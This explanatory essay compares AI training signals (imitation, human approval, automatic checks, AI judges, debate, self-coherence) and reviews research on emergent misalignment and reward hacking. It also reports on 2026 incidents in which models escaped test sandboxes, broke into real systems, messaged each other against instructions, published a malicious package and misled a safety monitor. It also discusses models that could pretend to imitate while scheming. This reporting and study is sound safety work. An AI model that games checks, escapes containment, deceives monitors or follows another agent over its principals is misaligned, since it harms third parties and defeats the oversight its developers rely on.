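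*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards based on marking schemes with a single overall score from an AI judge. In the best case, the marking schemes raised results on HealthBench, a medical test, by more than a quarter. But HealthBench is itself graded with marking schemes, so the training prepared models for that form of grading. The result is stronger evidence that models can learn to meet specific criteria than that doctors would find their answers much better.

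Written criteria don't make an AI judge agree with people. In the study of educational filters, a language model gave higher ratings than people who used the same criteria.

A marking scheme also depends on its writer knowing what a good answer should contain. If it gives a point for the right diagnosis but no penalty for wrong ones, a model can earn that point by listing as many diseases as possible. Penalties for false or unnecessary statements make this harder, but the judge then has to recognize which statements are false.

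### Judging each step

If a solution has ten steps and goes wrong at the seventh, training on a final-answer check makes all ten steps less probable, including the six correct ones. A judge that scores each step can reward the first six and penalize only the rest. It can also penalize a solution that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in mathematics solutions. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answers were correct. They then had a language model write many solutions to each of 500 test problems and used the reward models to choose among them.

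| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common final answer | 69.6% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% |

Judging steps clearly worked better here. But the researchers used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the language model that wrote them. Training could teach the language model to exploit the reward models' mistakes, for example by adding many easy, correct steps that don't advance the solution.

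The method assumes that a judge can recognize a sound step even when the whole problem is too hard. This is often true of algebra, where each line follows from the one before. It's less clear what a sound step would be in a business plan, which could fail even if every step looked reasonable. The method also assumes that the written steps are the reasoning that produced the answer. If they aren't, a model can learn to write a plausible derivation for an answer it reached some other way.

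### Having models argue against each other

In a debate, two models defend different answers and a judge decides which is right. Pointing out the other's errors helps each model win, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. A judge with ten minutes might miss a bug in a long program but could confirm it once one of the models had pointed out the line.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read the stories and quote them, and a program checked the quotations against the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

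Wen, Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, that more convincing models misled evaluators more often. The results probably differ because the debaters had opponents. A persuasive but false argument is less useful when an equally persuasive model explains what is wrong with it. The checked quotations probably also helped by giving the judges some evidence that neither side could invent.

Debate therefore assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, at least when both sides are equally skilled. This is plausible when a single quotation can settle the question, but less so when the answer depends on weighing hundreds of small pieces of evidence, or when both debaters learned the same myth from the web. If the myth is that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, for example, the debater assigned to deny it may have no good argument.

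### Training a model to agree with itself

The last method does without an outside judge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of questions and then search for the labels that fit together best. They call this internal coherence maximization. For questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$\alpha \sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled questions}) - (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

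The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. The second part penalizes labels that can't all be true. For example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be correct, and two responses can't each be better than the other.

One version of the method, designed for large datasets, works in rounds:

1. The model labels every question, and a program resolves any contradictions in favor of the more probable labels.
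2. The program divides the questions into several groups at random, but keeps questions that could contradict each other together.
3. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups, then relabels that group. The program resolves any new contradictions.
4. The program combines the new labels, the main model trains on them, and the next round begins.

This method is more demanding than rewarding the most common answer to a single question, which can reinforce a mistake the model makes often, because each label also has to fit with the labels of many other questions. If the model has labeled most of a set of arithmetic solutions correctly, a label that accepts a faulty solution will not fit, because no simple rule would produce both it and the other labels.

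Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that this method matched training on correct labels in tests that included mathematics and TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because labels that marked every popular myth as true would also be fairly consistent. On that test, at least, the model's labels matched the truth more than popular belief.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory of why such methods work. It treats debate, repeated self-labeling and internal coherence maximization as related ways of finding answers that are jointly probable under the pretrained model. These answers have a short description given what the model has already learned, so the methods favor simple explanations over arbitrary ones. On this account, the pretrained model is the best available starting point because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

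The theory also shows that the method still depends on human supervision. No one labels the new questions, but the model learned which answers fit together from text that people wrote. If that text is consistently wrong about a subject, the most coherent set of answers may be wrong too. Similarly, Krestnikov's models generally didn't favor correct solutions over a consistent false rule.

Self-agreement also fails when the model has no reason to consider the intended goal. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested it with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the labels were no better than chance. The model could easily have recognized such poems, but nothing in the questions indicated that it should prefer them.

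## Which training signal is safer?

Imitation is probably the safest signal for avoiding human extinction if a model copies only people. It protects less against ordinary harm, because people lie and cheat, and much of today's training text comes from other models. Rewards make models more capable, but in experiments, rewarding models for cheating has led to more serious misbehavior. Developers suspect this contributed to several incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into real computer systems, but they haven't proved it.

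### The case for copying people

Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and they argue that very few people who did would let everyone die. An AI system that took over and then allowed human extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Imitation training works against such an outcome because it makes a model harder to tell apart from the people it copies. They don't extend the argument to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk.

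*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) supports the argument with a formal result about an imitator that can ask the person it is copying what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, the result limits how likely it can be with the imitator acting instead. The imitator also needs to ask less and less often.

The earlier decomposition of the loss gives a simpler bound for an imitator that can't ask. Let $\varepsilon$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behavior and the model's over a whole task. If the person would never do a certain thing, the probability $q$ that the model does it satisfies

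$$q \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the probability is at most 1%. But the divergence adds up over a task. At 0.001 nats per token, it reaches 1 nat after 1,000 tokens, and the upper limit rises to 63%. The true probability may be far lower, but a small average error doesn't by itself rule out a rare disaster during a long task.

### Could a good imitator still be dangerous?

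"Achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "do what a person would do". The AI researcher David Krueger suggested in 2019 that an imitator might learn the simpler rule from examples that fit both. The best possible way to achieve a goal might then involve seizing control of everything that could help. Cohen and Hutter reply that the two rules are easy to tell apart, because people may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but nobody has taken over the world to make sure that a paper was good.

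This reply works well for a model with nearly the lowest possible loss. Real models can miss the best rule. On the star graph, planning would have lowered the loss, but ordinary training produced a shortcut. But that shortcut made the models bad at the puzzle, and this failure doesn't suggest that training would favor the ambitious rule Krueger described.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects instead that a model that can predict how people plan must be able to plan, and that its planning ability might identify controlling humans as the best way to reach its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a description of their effects, and that it produces only a plan. For example, a model can work out which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured without sending them. The model also only has to predict human planning,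 which is fairly good but a bit lazy.

The point about unsent emails is weaker for AI agents, because a program carries out the actions they choose. Cohen and Hutter can still argue that an agent's plans would be no better than a person's. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and we can learn little from history about what a person with thousands of copies of themselves would do.

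The third objection, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that a model might only pretend to be an imitator. Part of the model could have its own goal and realize that wrong predictions would lead the training program to change it. That part would then imitate people accurately until training ended, and pursue its goal afterwards.

Cohen and Hutter give two main reasons to doubt this. First, believing in a world that continues after the next adjustment wouldn't help the scheming part of the model predict text, so training wouldn't favor that belief. Second, the model would still need another part to work out what a person would do. The scheming part would only have to approve the result, which Cohen and Hutter say a rock could do just as well. Training would probably repurpose the scheming part's parameters for something more useful.

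They don't consider this second argument conclusive, because the two parts might share parameters. Language models also learn from text about how developers train them, so they have the information needed to scheme. Using this information plausibly wouldn't improve their predictions, but the case rests on theory, not experiments.

### Copying human vices and other models

Avoiding extinction is a low standard for safety. Cohen and Hutter point out that an imitator writing a story about an AI takeover couldn't include a plan that would work, because human authors don't know one. But people know how to commit fraud and blackmail, and have written about both at length. A perfect imitator of such people could do a lot of harm without threatening humanity's survival.

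The argument also assumes that the model copies people, but OpenAI trains on synthetic data from its earlier models, and DeepSeek trained a single model to match specialists that had learned from rewards. If the copied model cheats, a good imitator will cheat too. The model is still trained by imitation, but the fact that no human has ever taken over the world is no longer relevant to whether it is safe.

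Removing the bad examples may not be enough. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that one model's traits can pass to another through text that seems unrelated to those traits.

### A different fault for each signal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2026 that each training signal leads to its own kind of misbehavior:

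| Signal | Expected misbehavior | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Any vice found in the text | The 2023 Bing chatbot and emergent misalignment |
| Human approval | Flattery | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
| Automatic checks | Ruthless pursuit of the literal goal | The 2026 break-ins |
| AI judges | Trickery, such as overselling work and hiding its problems | Models that make difficult work look better than it is |

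An automatic check accepts any solution that meets its criteria, even a destructive one. An AI judge can usually tell what the instructions meant, so Byrnes expects models trained with one to take instructions too literally less often and to try to mislead the judge more often, especially on tasks too complex for the judge to follow. The more developers rely on a signal, the more they should see the misbehavior typical of it. Byrnes classifies behavior and makes no claim about hidden motives.

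The GPT-4o update fits the prediction about human approval, though OpenAI thought users' ratings were only part of the cause. Experiments in which empty responses fooled AI judges fit the prediction about trickery. The examples for imitation and automatic checks are harder to interpret.

### The Bing chatbot and emergent misalignment

Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot picked fights with users, acted jealous, and tried to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. As Byrnes understands it, the chatbot had been trained only by imitation. Imitation can explain how it learned to write jealous dialogue, since jealous lovers are common in human writing. But other chatbots of the time had learned from similar text and behaved much better, so any explanation of why Bing's did this so readily is still conjecture.

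Emergent misalignment is better evidence, because researchers can produce it on purpose. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly.

Vetter and colleagues measured the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight unrelated questions 30 times each. An AI judge rated between 16.7% and 35.0% of the answers as misaligned. After fine-tuning on good answers from the same fields, the rate was never above 0.42%, or one answer in 240. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates with 168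 questions: 26.8% after training on medical text, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the exact rates can change with the choice of questions, judge or threshold. They tested eight models on about 3,200 questions and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways.

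One leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned during pretraining. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal numbers that corresponded to a toxic character (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Strengthening the pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports such a pattern before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests the fine-tuning didn't create it.

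This supports Byrnes's view that the vices come from the training text, but two results complicate it. First, Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with rewards. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that favored wrong answers, and the model became broadly misaligned without seeing any examples of bad advice. Some versions described themselves in their reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. Rewards can therefore bring out vices that a model learned by imitation.

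Second, human writing has been a poor trigger for emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful patterns, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. The difference may come from the format, since a chatbot's job is to answer questions, or from something about text that models write.

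The experiments establish that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misbehavior and that certain internal patterns help control it. Researchers still dispute why it spreads so far. Besides the learned character, Domingues and colleagues list as possible explanations the intent that the training examples imply and features of the training process. The effect is easy to reverse in at least some cases. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code.

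### When cheating leads to worse behavior

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that rewarding models for cheating can have similarly broad effects. They trained models on coding tasks with checks that a model could fool. According to Jose and Stastny, the models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

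Jose and Stastny reproduced the wider misbehavior in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned on other evaluations, which included chances to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, which is good evidence that learning to cheat caused the change.

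How the training prompt presented cheating also affected the outcome. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned, even though the tasks and checks were the same. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with bad character, and the prompt broke that association. Another team tried to replicate the remedy and found no measurable benefit, so it may not be reliable.

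The results also vary between experiments. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. *Countdown-Code* (2026) examines whether models learn reward hacking from the rewards or have already picked it up from pretraining or demonstrations. Its results suggest that a tendency acquired before reward training can become much stronger once rewards favor it.

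Automatic checks can therefore lead to more than literalism, because a model that learns to exploit a check may then take on other vices it associates with cheating.

### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were taking a test of hacking skills and looked for answers on outside systems. They also left each other messages on an internal server, although they were supposed to work separately.

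Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages. Most of the models involved had already found the required answer by cheating. They kept hacking because they expected the grader to check how they had found it as well. The grader didn't check this, so the extra hacking brought no extra reward.

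This is close to Byrnes's ruthless literalism, but the models were pursuing a check they had imagined. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to search for hidden files and test the system's limits became more common and earned rewards. It concludes that this "may have contributed" to the break-in, and also blames missing safeguards. In later tests, ChatGPT's normal instructions and software made similar behavior up to 100 times rarer or more.

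Some of the models described the hacking as unethical and refused to take part. One hesitated over an unauthorized action, then went ahead when another model told it to, although that model had no authority to approve it.

Anthropic found four incidents of its own in records of past cybersecurity tests. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In all four, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that they were explaining away evidence that the targets were real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real,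 the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Anthropic could not find a single cause. It found milder examples of the same biased reasoning in reward training, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging them. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between models in how often they try to escape a test environment.

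An experiment supports that suspicion. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. It attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did. Rewards for cheating can therefore lead a model to attempt such an attack. But the models in the real incidents and their training differed in many other ways, so it is still conjecture that such rewards caused those incidents.

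The UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Several evaluators at once

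Developers often combine automatic checks with AI judges. Byrnes expects a model trained this way to work out which kind of evaluator it faces and misbehave accordingly. One objection is that many tasks use both, so any misbehavior that training rewards must satisfy both the automatic check and the judge.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task, of which 400 are correct and 600 are faulty. An automatic check and an AI judge each accept all the correct attempts and 20% of the faulty ones.

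| Evaluators | Faulty attempts accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 120 | 23% |
| Both, with unrelated mistakes | 24 | 6% |
| Both, with identical mistakes | 120 | 23% |

The second evaluator can greatly reduce the number of errors, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The remaining errors are harder to find because they pass the check and look right to the judge.

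A model's written reasoning can mislead a judge. In the repository incident, one of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the model may have misled the monitor unintentionally.

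OpenAI describes a more general fault it calls reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents whatever is grading it, such as a reward model, a test or a monitor, and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. If this is common, flattery, literalism and trickery may all result from the same tendency. The Hugging Face incident fits this description, since the models reasoned at length about the grader.

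### What imitation gives up

Neither side claims that imitation alone has produced the most capable models. Byrnes says companies relied mostly on imitation until mid-2024, then added more reward training to make their models more capable. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that developers train reward-driven agents to be as competent as possible and imitators to be as human-like as possible. An imitator limited to human abilities lacks much of what companies want from AI.

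The usual compromise is to train with rewards but penalize the model for moving too far from its imitative starting point. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this can fail if the starting model is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. A predictor that isn't sure how the person would act has to give some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives a harmful shortcut a 1% probability, and the shortcut earns 1 point more reward than honest work, training under the earlier formula with $\beta = 10$ raises the shortcut's probability to 99.6%.

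Rewards can also teach restraint. Anthropic built some training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded only models that accepted failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, then released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through reward training and finished training it with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, the copy's median score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the released model.
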